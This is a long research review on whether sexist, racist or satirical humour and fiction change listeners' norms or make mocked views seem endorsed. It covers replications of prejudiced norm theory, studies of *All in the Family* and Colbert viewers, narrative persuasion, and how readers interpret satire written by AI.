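The results were therefore 25 times more probable (1 ÷ 0.04) if there was no effect than if there was one. The chance that the effect is real also depends on how plausible it seemed beforehand, so a Bayes factor of 0.04 does not by itself mean a 4% chance. Multiplying the earlier odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Someone who thought the effect was as likely as not would start with odds of 1 to 1 and should now give it a probability of about 4%. Someone who was 80% sure of it would start at 4 to 1 and should now give it about 14%.

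The figure also depends on how large an effect the first hypothesis predicts. For the combined analysis, McLatchie and Thomae used a hypothesis that allowed for effects much larger than the original 0.09, which small effects fit poorly. When they tested each replication against an effect of about the original size, the Bayes factors were 0.17 and 0.31. The data were roughly six times more probable without the effect in one replication and three times in the other, which is moderate evidence against an effect of that size.

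McLatchie and Thomae's replications included no attention checks, and some participants entered irrelevant text when invited to write their own joke. Excluding those participants made little difference. More seriously, participants rated even the mainly neutral jokes as fairly sexist, at 3.63 out of 7 in the first replication and 3.10 in the second. The contrast between the two sets of jokes was therefore smaller than in the original study, which may have hidden a small effect.

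These results undermine the claim that a few sexist jokes make hostile men more willing to say they would commit rape. The replications did not measure what men think others will tolerate, so they do not directly test whether jokes change that belief. Nor did they repeat the experiments on the patronising supervisor or the funding cuts. A defender of the theory could argue that a kitchen joke might make a patronising remark seem acceptable in an office without doing the same for rape. That distinction is reasonable, but researchers did not make it when the rape findings seemed to support the theory.

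The failed replications are still a reason for caution about the older experiments, which also needed large samples because their results depend on an interaction with hostile sexism. The 2013 study of the newspaper staff had fewer participants than the rape study that failed to replicate. Its result and the earlier findings on perceived norms need their own preregistered replications.

In a newer experiment, *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people one of two clips of the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik, each just over a minute long. One had sexist jokes, including a rape joke, and the other had jokes that viewers found equally inappropriate but much less sexist. The sexist clip did not increase benevolent sexism, a set of outwardly positive but paternalistic beliefs about women. Weber and colleagues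 do not consider this strong evidence for or against prejudiced norm theory. They did not measure hostile sexism or ask viewers what other people would tolerate.

### Effects on the people the jokes target

Prejudiced norm theory deals with how jokes affect listeners who might discriminate, but a joke can also harm the people it mocks even when nobody else's behaviour changes. Woodzicka and Ford describe a 1998 experiment in which women reported more disgust and anger after sexist jokes than after non-sexist ones. Women who heard sexist jokes were also more likely to roll their eyes or cover their mouths than women who heard jokes about lawyers.

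To test for an effect on ambition, Weber and colleagues asked participants how interested they would be in leading a group task. Women were 0.37 standard deviations less interested than men after the sexist clip, but not significantly less interested after the other clip. The more important comparison is between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other one, whose interest differed by 0.31 standard deviations. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The researchers think the pattern suggests that the sexist jokes threatened women's identity, but they did not ask whether participants felt threatened. A single question about a fictitious task is also weak evidence about effects on careers.

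Phoenix, Craddock and colleagues (2026), in *'It's not really that funny'*, analysed interviews with 130 minority ethnic pupils aged 13 to 18 in London and Bristol about colourist humour, which mocks people for dark skin or for features that people do not associate with whiteness. Of these pupils, 115 described such jokes at their current or previous schools. Some said nobody took offence, especially among friends. Others said the jokes hurt people and made them self-conscious about their skin.

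Several pupils described laughing at jokes they disliked. A 14-year-old girl said she had giggled along with classmates who were mocking a boy's dark skin. The last time she told them such a joke wasn't funny, they said she only thought so because she was Black. A boy of the same age said that targets always laughed but that he knew they felt hurt. When targets laugh because they feel unable to object, bystanders could easily mistake the laughter for consent and find the joke more acceptable.

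Phoenix and colleagues argue that colourist humour normalises discrimination, partly because pupils with dark skin tell the jokes too. The interviews support this interpretation, but they cannot show how much the jokes changed anyone's norms. The figure of 115 out of 130 cannot be used to estimate how common the jokes are in British schools, because the researchers recruited volunteers in two cities and added prompts about teasing for younger pupils.

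Joking can also protect the person who makes the remark. McLatchie and Thomae cite earlier research suggesting that people are less likely to see sexism when it is expressed as humour. If the target objects, she may therefore have to persuade others that the speaker was being sexist.

### Humorous hate on social media

Researchers have documented the spread of humorous hate online more thoroughly than its effects. VOX-Pol's *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour* describes how far-right activists adapt popular memes that originally had no political meaning to make audiences more receptive to radical views. In a 2022 German survey, 39% of young people said they had encountered hateful content in private chats. These findings show that the material circulates and that some people post it hoping to shift norms, but they don't show that it has that effect.

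Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026), in *Subtle Cues, Major Shifts*, tracked the eye movements of 141 mostly young social media users in Germany and asked them how acceptable they found several kinds of hostile post. Participants found derogatory humour more acceptable than explicit hostility and gave it at least as much visual attention.

Participants may have found mocking posts more acceptable than openly hateful ones because the hostility was indirect, not because of the humour. They also found "fear speech", which portrays a group as a serious threat, more acceptable than explicit hostility, although it isn't funny. Mocking and openly hateful posts also tend to differ in what they say, so the result cannot show what happens when someone adds a joke to an otherwise unchanged message. And finding one post acceptable doesn't necessarily change a person's idea of what others will tolerate.

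Josupeit (2026), in *Should I Speak or Should I Go?*, found no sign that other people's silence makes hate seem more acceptable in private chats. She asked 1,090 German speakers to imagine that someone had posted a racist meme in a group chat. In different versions of the scenario, all, some or none of the other members responded. How many responded made no significant difference to whether participants intended to comment. Participants were more willing to comment, and less inclined to leave, when they imagined a group of close friends.

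Thomas and colleagues had found that angry reactions to a homophobic clip encouraged people to object. Josupeit's result need not conflict with theirs, because she varied whether the others responded, and people may learn more about a group's norms from a visible objection than from silence. Her participants also predicted what they would do, and people may be more willing to confront a friend in a hypothetical situation than in real life.

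### Humorous hateful videos made with AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI-generated racist or sexist comedy videos make prejudice seem more acceptable. The closest evidence is about whether people accept the jokes themselves. In interviews for *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, participants generally welcomed an AI comedian's jokes about its own limitations but were uneasy about jokes that ridiculed vulnerable people. Some worried that AI comedy would repeat human biases.

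Prejudiced norm theory suggests that the effect of such a video depends on how it reaches the viewer. In Ford's experiments, the relevant norm belonged to a particular group, such as an office or the other participants. Someone who finds an anonymous AI-generated clip while alone has no obvious group to draw conclusions about. If a colleague posts the same clip in a work chat, the viewer can reasonably infer something about what people at work find acceptable. Knowing that an AI system with no opinions wrote the joke would matter little, because the colleague chose to share it.

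The number of videos could also matter. Josupeit cites a 2022 study by Wachs and colleagues in which people who perceived more hate speech around them were also more motivated to engage in it. This association does not establish that frequency was the cause. But if people treat frequency as a sign of what others accept, one person with a video generator could make racist jokes look commonplace by posting hundreds of them, even if no one else had come to approve of them.

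## Do viewers of satire know which views are being mocked?

Viewers usually recognise satire as comedy, but they do not always agree on whom it mocks. Researchers found this with two American television programmes, *All in the Family* in the 1970s and *The Colbert Report* in the 2000s. Viewers with different attitudes found each programme about equally funny, but those closer to the parodied views were more likely to admire the character who voiced them, or to believe that the performer meant what he said.

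Satire makes endorsement harder to judge because satirists voice the views they are attacking. In Goffman's terms, a satirist is the animator and author of a line but not its principal, the person whose position it expresses. Viewers have to infer this from the delivery, the setting and what they know about the performer. Those who get it wrong may take an attack on bigotry as support for it.

### Archie Bunker's admirers

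The American network CBS first broadcast *All in the Family* in January 1971. Its main character, Archie Bunker, insulted ethnic minorities and argued with his liberal son-in-law, Mike Stivic. The producer, Norman Lear, and Carroll O'Connor, who played Archie, said the show made Americans face their prejudices and laugh at themselves for having them. Critics such as the novelist Laura Hobson objected that it made a bigot lovable.

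The social psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a survey of the show's viewers in 1974. They questioned 237 white high school students, aged 14 to 18, in a small town in the American Midwest. They also randomly selected 168 Canadian adults from voting records and interviewed the 130 who agreed to take part. *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (Johnson, 1976) describes these methods in detail.

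Both samples answered 11 questions about the programme and six about their attitudes to ethnic groups. For the Canadians, the researchers replaced two questions about Black people with questions about Canadian Indians and French Canadians. They then split each sample at the median, so half counted as high in prejudice and half as low.

The two halves found the show about equally enjoyable and funny. They differed more in their reactions to its characters, although only two of the differences were statistically significant in both countries.

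| More common among viewers high in prejudice | Significant among US students | Significant among Canadian adults |
|---|---|---|
| Admiring Archie more than Mike | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking that Archie wins in the end | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking that Archie makes more sense than Mike | Yes | No |
| Condoning Archie's ethnic slurs | No | Yes |
| Not seeing Archie as the one the show makes fun of | No | Yes |
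| Watching the show often | Yes | No |

Even among the more prejudiced viewers in each country, most thought Mike made more sense than Archie. Popular accounts tend to make the result sound more uniform than it was. According to Longreads, most bigoted viewers did not perceive the programme as satirical and saw nothing wrong with Archie's slurs. "High in prejudice" meant only that a viewer scored in the upper half of the sample. As Johnson notes, Vidmar and Rokeach offered no evidence that their six questions were a valid measure of prejudice.

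Vidmar and Rokeach concluded that prejudiced viewers misread the satire and then kept watching because the show seemed to agree with them. A single survey cannot establish that order. Some viewers may have understood that the writers were mocking Archie and admired him anyway. The question about who makes more sense measures agreement with a character. The American students showed no significant difference on the question about whom the show makes fun of, which comes closer to measuring perceived endorsement.

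### Surveys that found a different pattern

Later surveys supported the claim that prejudiced white viewers sympathise with Archie, but not the claim that prejudice draws people to the show. In 1973, John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht questioned 118 white and 71 Black adults in a city in the American South. The more prejudiced white participants liked Archie more, agreed with him more and were more likely to think his racial views were valid. They were also more likely to think the show would harm race relations, so they did not see it simply as good publicity for their views. Racial attitudes were not strongly related to how much people enjoyed the show or how often they watched it. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the survey in 1975.

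Brigham and Giesbrecht found no significant link between Black participants' racial attitudes and whether they liked or agreed with Archie. Black participants who most enjoyed the show disagreed with him more than those who enjoyed it less.

Viewers who liked Archie Bunker of *All in the Family* did not always agree with him. In 1972, Stuart Surlin interviewed 265 adult viewers in Athens, Georgia, and measured how dogmatic they were, or how rigidly they held their beliefs. Highly dogmatic viewers tended to agree with the characters they liked and disagree with those they disliked. Less dogmatic viewers could like Archie and still reject his opinions.

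Johnson then surveyed students at a private school in Dallas and analysed 90 responses, 33 of them from Jewish students, whom Archie's insults targeted. Dogmatism did not predict whether students watched the show, liked Archie or thought he was the character the show mocked most. Of the 89 students who answered, 84 said Mike made more sense than Archie, but only 34 named Archie as the character the show mocked most, while 47 named his wife, Edith.

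This result suggests a problem with the question. Archie belittles Edith on screen, so students thinking about insults between characters instead of the writers' attitude could reasonably have named her. A viewer may therefore understand a satire and still seem to misidentify its target.

None of these surveys could show whether watching the programme had changed anyone, because each recorded attitudes and reactions at one time. A panel study, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, can measure change more directly. *Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976) used a panel in the Netherlands to examine the reactions of 503 people to eight broadcasts of *All in the Family*. It examined separately whether intolerant people chose to watch, how they interpreted the show and what they remembered. It also covered whether Dutch viewers thought the show was relevant to their own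 society, since they might regard Archie as a purely American problem.

### Stephen Colbert and the straight face

In *All in the Family*, Mike argued back, which gave viewers some indication that Archie's views were being mocked. Stephen Colbert gave them less on *The Colbert Report*, where he played a conservative television pundit who shared his name, and he rarely broke character. Researchers call this deadpan satire, in which the performer states the mocked view without signalling disagreement. The shared name also made it easy to confuse Colbert with his role.

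In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 students at a large university in the American Midwest a three-minute clip of Stephen Colbert to find out how they interpreted him. In the clip, Colbert introduces the radio host Amy Goodman as a "super liberal lefty", tells her that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong, and defends embedding journalists with troops in Iraq. Participants placed their politics on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about Colbert, including that he "pretends to be joking but really means what he says".

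More conservative participants were more likely to think Colbert meant what he said about liberals (B = 0.377 for each step on the seven-point scale, p < 0.001). They were also more likely to think he was socially conservative and personally disliked liberal ideas. Their tendency to call him a Republican narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' politics made no significant difference to how funny they found him.

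These were differences of degree. Each step to the right in a student's ideology added about 0.12 points to their rating of Colbert's social conservatism on a five-point scale, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.7 points between a very liberal and a very conservative student who are otherwise alike. Women were more likely than men to think he meant what he said, and this gap was larger than the one produced by four steps of ideology. The researchers did not set out to explain the gender gap.

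In an interview for WNYC Studios, LaMarre said that conservatives understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative but believed his real target was liberal thinking. She was correcting press reports that presented the study as evidence that conservatives did not get the joke. She compared the situation to a hurtful remark followed by "I'm just kidding", which leaves listeners wondering whether the speaker meant it. The host quoted Maggie Gallagher, the president of a group opposed to gay marriage, who had written that Colbert was a "double agent" who was "pretending to pretend to be a conservative".

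LaMarre's correction fits the equal ratings for funniness, but the questionnaire tested it only indirectly. One of the three statements used to measure sincerity was that Colbert "uses satire and is not serious at all". A conservative who thought Colbert was using satire to make a serious point against liberals would have agreed with the first half of that statement and disagreed with the second. A direct question about whom Colbert was mocking would have been clearer.

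The study also cannot show that the deadpan delivery caused the disagreement. Every participant saw the same clip of Colbert in character, so there was no comparison group that saw him out of character. About 95% had already watched the show at least sometimes, and their existing opinions of him may have influenced their answers. People who watched it more often were less likely to think he was sincere, perhaps because they had seen more hints that he was joking, or because people who think he is joking enjoy the show more.

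LaMarre and colleagues also suggested that misreading Colbert may influence viewers' own opinions. More conservative students were more favourable to embedding journalists with troops, but this association fell from 0.112 to 0.011 once the researchers accounted for what each student thought Colbert believed. Conservatives may have thought Colbert shared the conservative position and moved closer to him. But students who already supported embedding might equally have assumed that a host they found funny agreed with them. Both explanations fit the results, because the researchers measured students' own opinions and their perceptions of Colbert's after the clip. The researchers did not claim that perceptions of Colbert drove the students' attitudes.

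### Why a deadpan clip can leave viewers as far apart as before

A viewer's earlier beliefs matter most when a performance gives little evidence of what the performer thinks. As an invented example, suppose one viewer starts out 60% sure that a host is sincere and another only 10% sure. Both then watch him praise a policy with a straight face.

As with the sexist-joke studies, each viewer should multiply their earlier odds that the host is sincere by a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the clip if he is sincere divided by its probability if he is joking. A good deadpan performer behaves exactly as a sincere pundit would, so the clip is equally likely either way. The Bayes factor is then 1, and neither viewer has any reason to change their mind.

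Now suppose the host briefly laughs at his own line, and a joker is five times likelier to do this than a sincere pundit. The ratio becomes 1/5. The first viewer's odds that he is sincere fall from 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) to 0.3, a probability of 23%. The second viewer's odds fall from about 0.11 to 0.02, a probability of 2%. Both now think he is probably joking, and the gap between them has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 21.

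| What the viewers see | First viewer's belief that the host is sincere | Second viewer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 10% |
| A deadpan clip that is equally likely either way | 60% | 10% |
| A cue five times likelier from a joker | 23% | 2% |
| A line that each viewer counts as two-to-one evidence for their own side | 75% | 5% |

LaMarre and colleagues contrast Colbert with Jon Stewart, the host of *The Daily Show*, who gave such cues by stepping out of character, commenting on his own segments and laughing at himself. A disclaimer could have the same effect if viewers notice and believe it.

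The last row of the table is a stronger claim. LaMarre and colleagues argue that deadpan satire polarises viewers. A clip that two viewers both treat as neutral cannot widen the gap between them. Each has to interpret the same line as evidence for what they already think. The researchers cite experiments by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning in which people saw an ambiguous figure as either the letter B or the number 13, depending on which brought them a reward. Viewers of Colbert may have a similar motive to see him as an ally. However, a difference between conservatives and liberals after one clip fits the second row and the last equally well. To determine which row is correct, researchers would need to measure how each person's view of Colbert changed while watching.

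### Discounting a message as just a joke

Even a viewer who correctly identifies the target may discount the satirist's message, setting it aside as "just a joke" instead of weighing it as an argument. Discounting differs from inattention, because a viewer can follow every step of a comic routine about gun laws and still decide that it has no bearing on their opinion of those laws.

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested this idea in 2007. In their first study, 212 students read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the material funnier tended to like Maher more, read more closely and argue back less in their heads. All three responses should make a message more persuasive, but these students also tended to discount the message more.

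In the second study, 204 students read a message based on the comedy of Chris Rock. The researchers varied how funny it was and whether they attributed it to him. Students thought about the humorous and serious versions to a similar depth but discounted the humorous ones more. The comic transcript was no more persuasive at first, but its influence had grown a week later, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a message's content longer than their reason for dismissing it.

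Humour may therefore only delay a message's effect on an audience. A satirical routine could look harmless in a study that measures attitudes immediately afterwards, even if people later remember its claims without the joke. The evidence for this delay comes from students reading transcripts, so it does not show what happens when a performer's voice and face remind people that they are watching comedy.

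The researchers also had trouble making a serious version of Maher's routine for comparison. In one monologue, he argued that gun policy should cover only the weapons that existed in the time of the Founding Fathers, such as muskets. Presented seriously, the proposal would just look like a bad argument. Removing the comedy from some satire changes what the words claim, which limits how well anyone can isolate the effect of the comic presentation.

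Whether viewers dismiss a satirist's statements as jokes depends on whether they think he believes them. In the WNYC Studios interview, LaMarre said that more conservative participants also rated Colbert as a more credible source of political information. If they thought he was using humour to make points he believed, they had less reason to dismiss those points. Liberals who thought he meant none of it did not have that reason to trust what his character said. Misjudging a satirist's sincerity could therefore make the mocked view seem both endorsed and credible.

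### Overall effects on learning and persuasion

The most comprehensive evidence on satirical news is *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022), a meta-analysis of 70 experiments with 22,969 participants. It compared satirical news with regular news containing similar information, and with control messages containing no relevant information.

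People had more positive emotional responses to satirical news than to regular news, and they discounted it more. They learned more from satire than from the control messages but no more than from regular news. This suggests that people learn from the information in satire and that the jokes don't affect how much they learn.

Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire persuades people overall. It was more persuasive among Republicans than among other voters, among students than in the general population, and on television than online or in print. It was also more persuasive when it targeted social actors. The average effect could be weak because different processes work against each other. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* also considers this explanation. Enjoyment may draw people towards the satirist's view while discounting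 leads them to set it aside.

These averages do not show whether satire makes the mocked view seem endorsed. A viewer may learn the facts in a segment and keep the same opinion, yet be wrong about which side the host is on. The participants in the Colbert study were students watching a television clip, which is close to the conditions that produced larger persuasive effects, so its suggestion that viewers moved towards the opinions they attributed to Colbert may not apply to an older audience reading satire online.

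### When an AI system writes the satire

LaMarre told WNYC Studios that well-known conservative hosts would be poor subjects for a similar study, because audiences already know where they stand. She needed a performer who stayed ambiguous on and off camera. An AI-generated satirist like Larry Feinberg has no life off camera, so viewers have to base their starting belief on something else, such as the website that published the piece, the account that shared it or their opinion of AI.

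People judging an AI's statement can also consider whether the system made a mistake, an explanation that hardly arises with Colbert. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested this with 59 native Mandarin speakers. Participants read short exchanges, such as one in which a person said "I ate fried chicken all day today" and received the reply "You ate so healthily!" Both groups read identical replies, but the researchers told 30 participants that the replies came from a person and 29 that they came from an AI companion.

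Each participant saw 40 of these ironic exchanges and later explained the mismatched replies. Participants interpreted 842 replies (about 70%) as irony when they thought a person had written them, and 634 (about 55%) when they thought an AI had. They attributed 177 of the human's replies (about 15%) to a misunderstanding, compared with 455 of the AI's (about 39%). Once they had decided that a reply was ironic, they were about as likely to call it sarcastic or humorous when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a person had.

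Recordings of brain activity were consistent with this. A response that researchers associate with reinterpreting a sentence was stronger for ironic replies than for literal ones, but the difference was smaller when participants thought an AI was speaking (0.35 microvolts, compared with 0.62). Rao and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into finding an intended meaning behind an AI's words. They also acknowledge that some scripted replies may have seemed unnatural, and that participants may have been too polite to accuse a person of misunderstanding.

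The finding matters for satire because someone who takes a line for a malfunction doesn't think anyone meant it. The AI label may therefore make an offensive satirical line seem less endorsed, but it may also prevent the audience from noticing that the line criticises anything. However, two-line exchanges about food differ greatly from political comedy. People expect irony on a satirical website or in a comedy club, and the participants had no such setting.

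Believing that an AI wrote a joke does not seem to make it less funny. In *A funny companion* (2025), participants rated humorous lines as funnier than control lines by 1.63 points when the lines were attributed to a person and by 1.94 points when they were attributed to an AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI label may affect whether people see an intention behind a remark more than whether they find it amusing.

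Readers may also take AI-written satire for a person's work, since they may not be able to tell from the writing. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, asked people to rate headlines from *The Onion*, an American satirical publication, and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, a much weaker model than those available in 2026, without telling them which were which. On average, the imitations were about as funny as the professionals' headlines. But a headline's funniness is weak evidence that readers know whom it mocks, since liberals and conservatives found Colbert equally funny but disagreed about whom he was mocking.

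A misreading may also do more damage when the model relies on stereotypes for its humour, because a reader who misses the joke sees the stereotype without recognising that it may be the target. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) compared serious headlines with satirical ones by ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct. The satirical versions contained more stereotypes for all three models and more toxic language for all but Mistral-Instruct. Headlines that human judges found funny were also more likely to contain stereotypes.

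Researchers do not yet appear to have asked readers of AI-written satire whose views they think it mocks, but some have asked AI models a similar question about human satire. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from its Australian counterpart, *The Betoota Advocate*. They asked models to identify the real person, event or phenomenon behind each article and explain how the satire worked.

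In one version of the task, the researchers told the models to treat the article as the work of an unreliable narrator, whose account should not be taken at face value. The models had to describe what the narrator claims, what the implied author believes and how the difference creates the satire. For example, one headline announced that a girlfriend had paused her scrolling to declare that she would read 20 books this year. The narrator treats this as a serious change of habit, while the implied author expects her to go on scrolling.

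Four small models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 at identifying the target, and they often presented the articles' invented people and events as real. Two much more capable OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 4.1 and 4.5 on 100 Australian articles, and their explanations were close to perfect. Instructions that broke the task into steps and mentioned a narrator improved the small models' explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons. Most of the benefit probably came from the steps, because the same steps without the narrator usually helped even more.

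Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned all of these scores. When three of the researchers checked 50 responses, they agreed reasonably well with one another about the satire's target but poorly about the quality of the explanations. The near-perfect explanation scores are therefore less reliable than the large gap in identifying targets.

Gupta and colleagues found that strong models can often identify the target of satire that people wrote with a target in mind, but AI-written satire may not have one. If someone asks a model for 50 headlines in the style of *The Onion* and posts them all without choosing among them, some may present a prejudiced claim in a straight-faced tone with no identifiable criticism of it. Readers who disagree about what such a headline mocks would not necessarily be misreading it.

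## Do narrators and fictional characters lend belief to what they say?

Stephen Colbert never told his viewers whether he meant his lines, so they could reasonably disagree about it. But people infer a speaker's beliefs from the words even when they know that someone else chose the position or wrote the script, which is a form of perceived endorsement. Fiction can also persuade readers of false claims, whether or not they think the author believes them.

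Experiments support both effects, although telling a story seems to change beliefs only slightly more than stating the same case plainly. Researchers know much less about chatbots that play characters. The 2026 studies described below examined what users write or what chatbots say and did not measure whose views users think a character expresses.

### Inferring attitudes from assigned words

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude to Castro. The researchers said that another student had written it in a politics exam. In some versions the exam question required the writer to take a particular side, and in others the writer could choose. Participants predicted how the writer would answer ten questions, which gave a score from 10 (strongly anti-Castro)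 to 70 (strongly pro-Castro).

In a second experiment, with 97 students, the essay became the opening statement for a college debate. The team's adviser had either assigned the debater a side or let the debater choose.

| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam essay, question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
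| Debate, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, adviser assigned the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Knowing that someone else had chosen the side only halved the gap in both experiments. Participants had noticed the instructions. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro debate speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at 2.08, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves, but this made no consistent difference to their estimates.

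The inference has some basis. A debater who disliked Castro enough could have refused the assignment, and a writer who produces good pro-Castro arguments may know them because he finds them convincing. In a third experiment, Jones and Harris tried to weaken the second reason by making it clear that ready-made arguments were available. They played 125 men a tape of a student who had received a list of arguments and $2.50 to record a speech for or against racial segregation. Listeners still thought the student leaned towards the side he had been told to defend. They also inferred his opinions on subjects the speech had not covered, such as trade unions.

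Participants disagreed most about what the writers who had to defend Castro really believed, and their guesses tended to resemble their own opinions. The correlation was 0.50 among only ten people in the exam experiment and 0.93 among only seven in the debate experiment. Colbert's viewers may also have guessed that he shared their opinions when they had little other evidence of his.

### Confusing actors with their roles

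In Goffman's terms, a debater with an assigned side is still the author of the speech, because they choose the arguments and the wording. A film actor is usually only the animator, because a screenwriter supplies the position and the words. Viewers should therefore learn even less about an actor from a role than about a debater from a speech.

In *The fundamental attribution error in attributing fictional figures' characteristics to the actors*, Tal-Or and Papirman (2007) found that viewers attribute a character's traits to the actor. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain behaviour by personality and overlook the situation, in this case the script. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2014), participants read some accurate biographical information about a male actor, then watched a ten-minute film scene in which he played either a kind, sympathetic man or a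 ruthless, brutal one. Participants who saw the kind character rated the actor higher on positive traits.

In a second study, some participants watched both scenes. This did not reduce the effect, even though it should have shown them that the man was acting. Their ratings mostly followed whichever scene they had watched last. Viewers who felt more absorbed in the drama were more likely to confuse the actor with the role. The researchers measured absorption but did not vary it, so they could not tell whether absorption caused the confusion.

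These studies measured impressions of personality. A viewer who finds an actor cold after watching him play a villain hasn't necessarily concluded that he shares the villain's politics. Jones and Harris provide better evidence about opinions, but they presented their speakers as real students, not fictional characters. Neither set of experiments shows what viewers conclude when an animated character with no actor behind it states a political view. Viewers might attribute the view to the writer, the studio or nobody.

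### How stories change readers' beliefs

Someone who picks up a leaflet about the dangers of smoking knows it is meant to change people's behaviour, and may think of counterarguments. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain why a story might meet less resistance. Readers absorbed in a plot, a state psychologists call *transportation*, may not notice an attempt to persuade them. They may also have little attention to spare for checking facts, or not want to spoil their enjoyment by doing so.

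Some theorists add that people initially accept any statement in the course of understanding it. Rejecting it then takes extra effort, which an absorbed reader is unlikely to make. If this is right, a false claim could influence even readers who know they are reading fiction.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this with 81 people in Cologne. Of these, 58 read one of two versions of *The Kidnapping*, a 19-page story about a student whose family and friends stage his abduction. Each version contained 16 claims about the real world, half of them false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Each claim that was true in one version was false in the other. The other 23 people read an unrelated story. All participants rated their agreement with statements about the topics of the 16 claims on a nine-point scale.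 Half did so immediately after reading, and half about two weeks later.

People who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than readers of the unrelated story did, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points two weeks later. True claims made no significant difference, probably because most people already believed them. At first, readers were less sure of their answers about the false claims than about the true ones, but this difference had almost disappeared after two weeks. People who enjoy careful thinking were no less susceptible to the false claims than anyone else.

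Appel and Richter interpret the growth as a sleeper effect, like the one researchers found with Chris Rock's comedy, but they did not test whether readers had forgotten that the claims came from a story.

The growth is also less certain than it appears. Different people answered at the two times, and each figure has a standard error of 0.13, so the increase of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.18 (√(0.13² + 0.13²)), which is too large to rule out chance. The researchers' own test was significant because it compared false claims with true ones. The gap in agreement between the two widened from 0.34 to 0.76, partly because agreement after true claims rose slightly.

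Larger reviews confirm that stories can change beliefs. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants in total. The correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was 0.17. If half the participants had read the story and half had not, that would be a difference in agreement of about 0.35 standard deviations between the two groups. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19.

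However, a story's influence on beliefs could come entirely from the information in it. To address this, Oschatz and Marker combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive overall, by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups up to six months later. For beliefs alone, the advantage was 0.02 immediately and 0.11 later, and neither differed significantly from zero. The overall advantage did not grow significantly over time, although Appel and Richter's result suggests that it might. Xu (2022) reached a similar conclusion from 50 studies comparing stories with statistics as evidence. The correlation between the type of evidence and persuasion was only 0.016 and not statistically significant.

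The comparison with a non-narrative message is more useful for studying presentation wrappers because it estimates what the story adds to a claim. It is still an imperfect test, since turning a brochure into a story changes its wording and usually some of its content, whereas a true wrapper leaves the statement unchanged.

The evidence that absorption explains the advantage is also weak. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, transportation (absorption in the story) accounted for about 0.01 of the immediate difference of 0.14 and none of the later difference. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports that one narrative had different effects on transportation and counterarguing in three samples, so a story that reduces counterarguing in one audience may not do so in another.

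### Believing a claim without thinking the author believes it

A reader of *The Kidnapping* could start to doubt that exercise is healthy without wondering what the author thinks. Appel and Richter asked only about readers' own beliefs, so their results are evidence of persuasion, not of perceived endorsement.

The Castro experiments show that readers can also attribute a view to a writer without adopting it themselves. After estimating the writer's attitude, participants recorded their own. In the debate experiment, their own attitudes were on average almost the same whichever speech they had read, although the speech strongly affected what they thought the debater believed. The essays were deliberately mediocre and only about 200 words long, so better arguments might have changed more minds.

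People who complain about offensive fiction often confuse persuasion with perceived endorsement. Suppose an AI system writes a story in which a likeable doctor says that vaccines are useless. Some readers might believe the doctor, which is persuasion. Others might reject the claim but suspect that the company behind the system believes it, which is perceived endorsement. An experiment would need separate questions about readers' own views on vaccines and the views they attribute to the company. It should repeat the question about vaccines a few weeks later, in case readers remember the claim but forget its source.

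### Reliable and unreliable narrators

Readers usually rely on a narrator to tell them what happens in a story, but they expect characters to be mistaken or dishonest at times, so a factual claim could be more convincing when the narrator states it. Appel and Richter's study of *The Kidnapping* can't show whether this is true, because the characters exchange the claims in conversation in the original version of the story, and the study varied whether the claims were true, not who made them.

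An unreliable narrator is one whose account the audience has reason to doubt, such as a boastful liar. Audiences who notice the unreliability have a reason to reject the narrator's claims and to suppose that the author doesn't share them. The studies of fiction and assigned speeches suggest two ways in which this protection could fail:

- **Readers may forget the narrator.** If people remember a claim for longer than they remember its source, a narrator's dishonesty would protect them less after two weeks than on the day they read the story.
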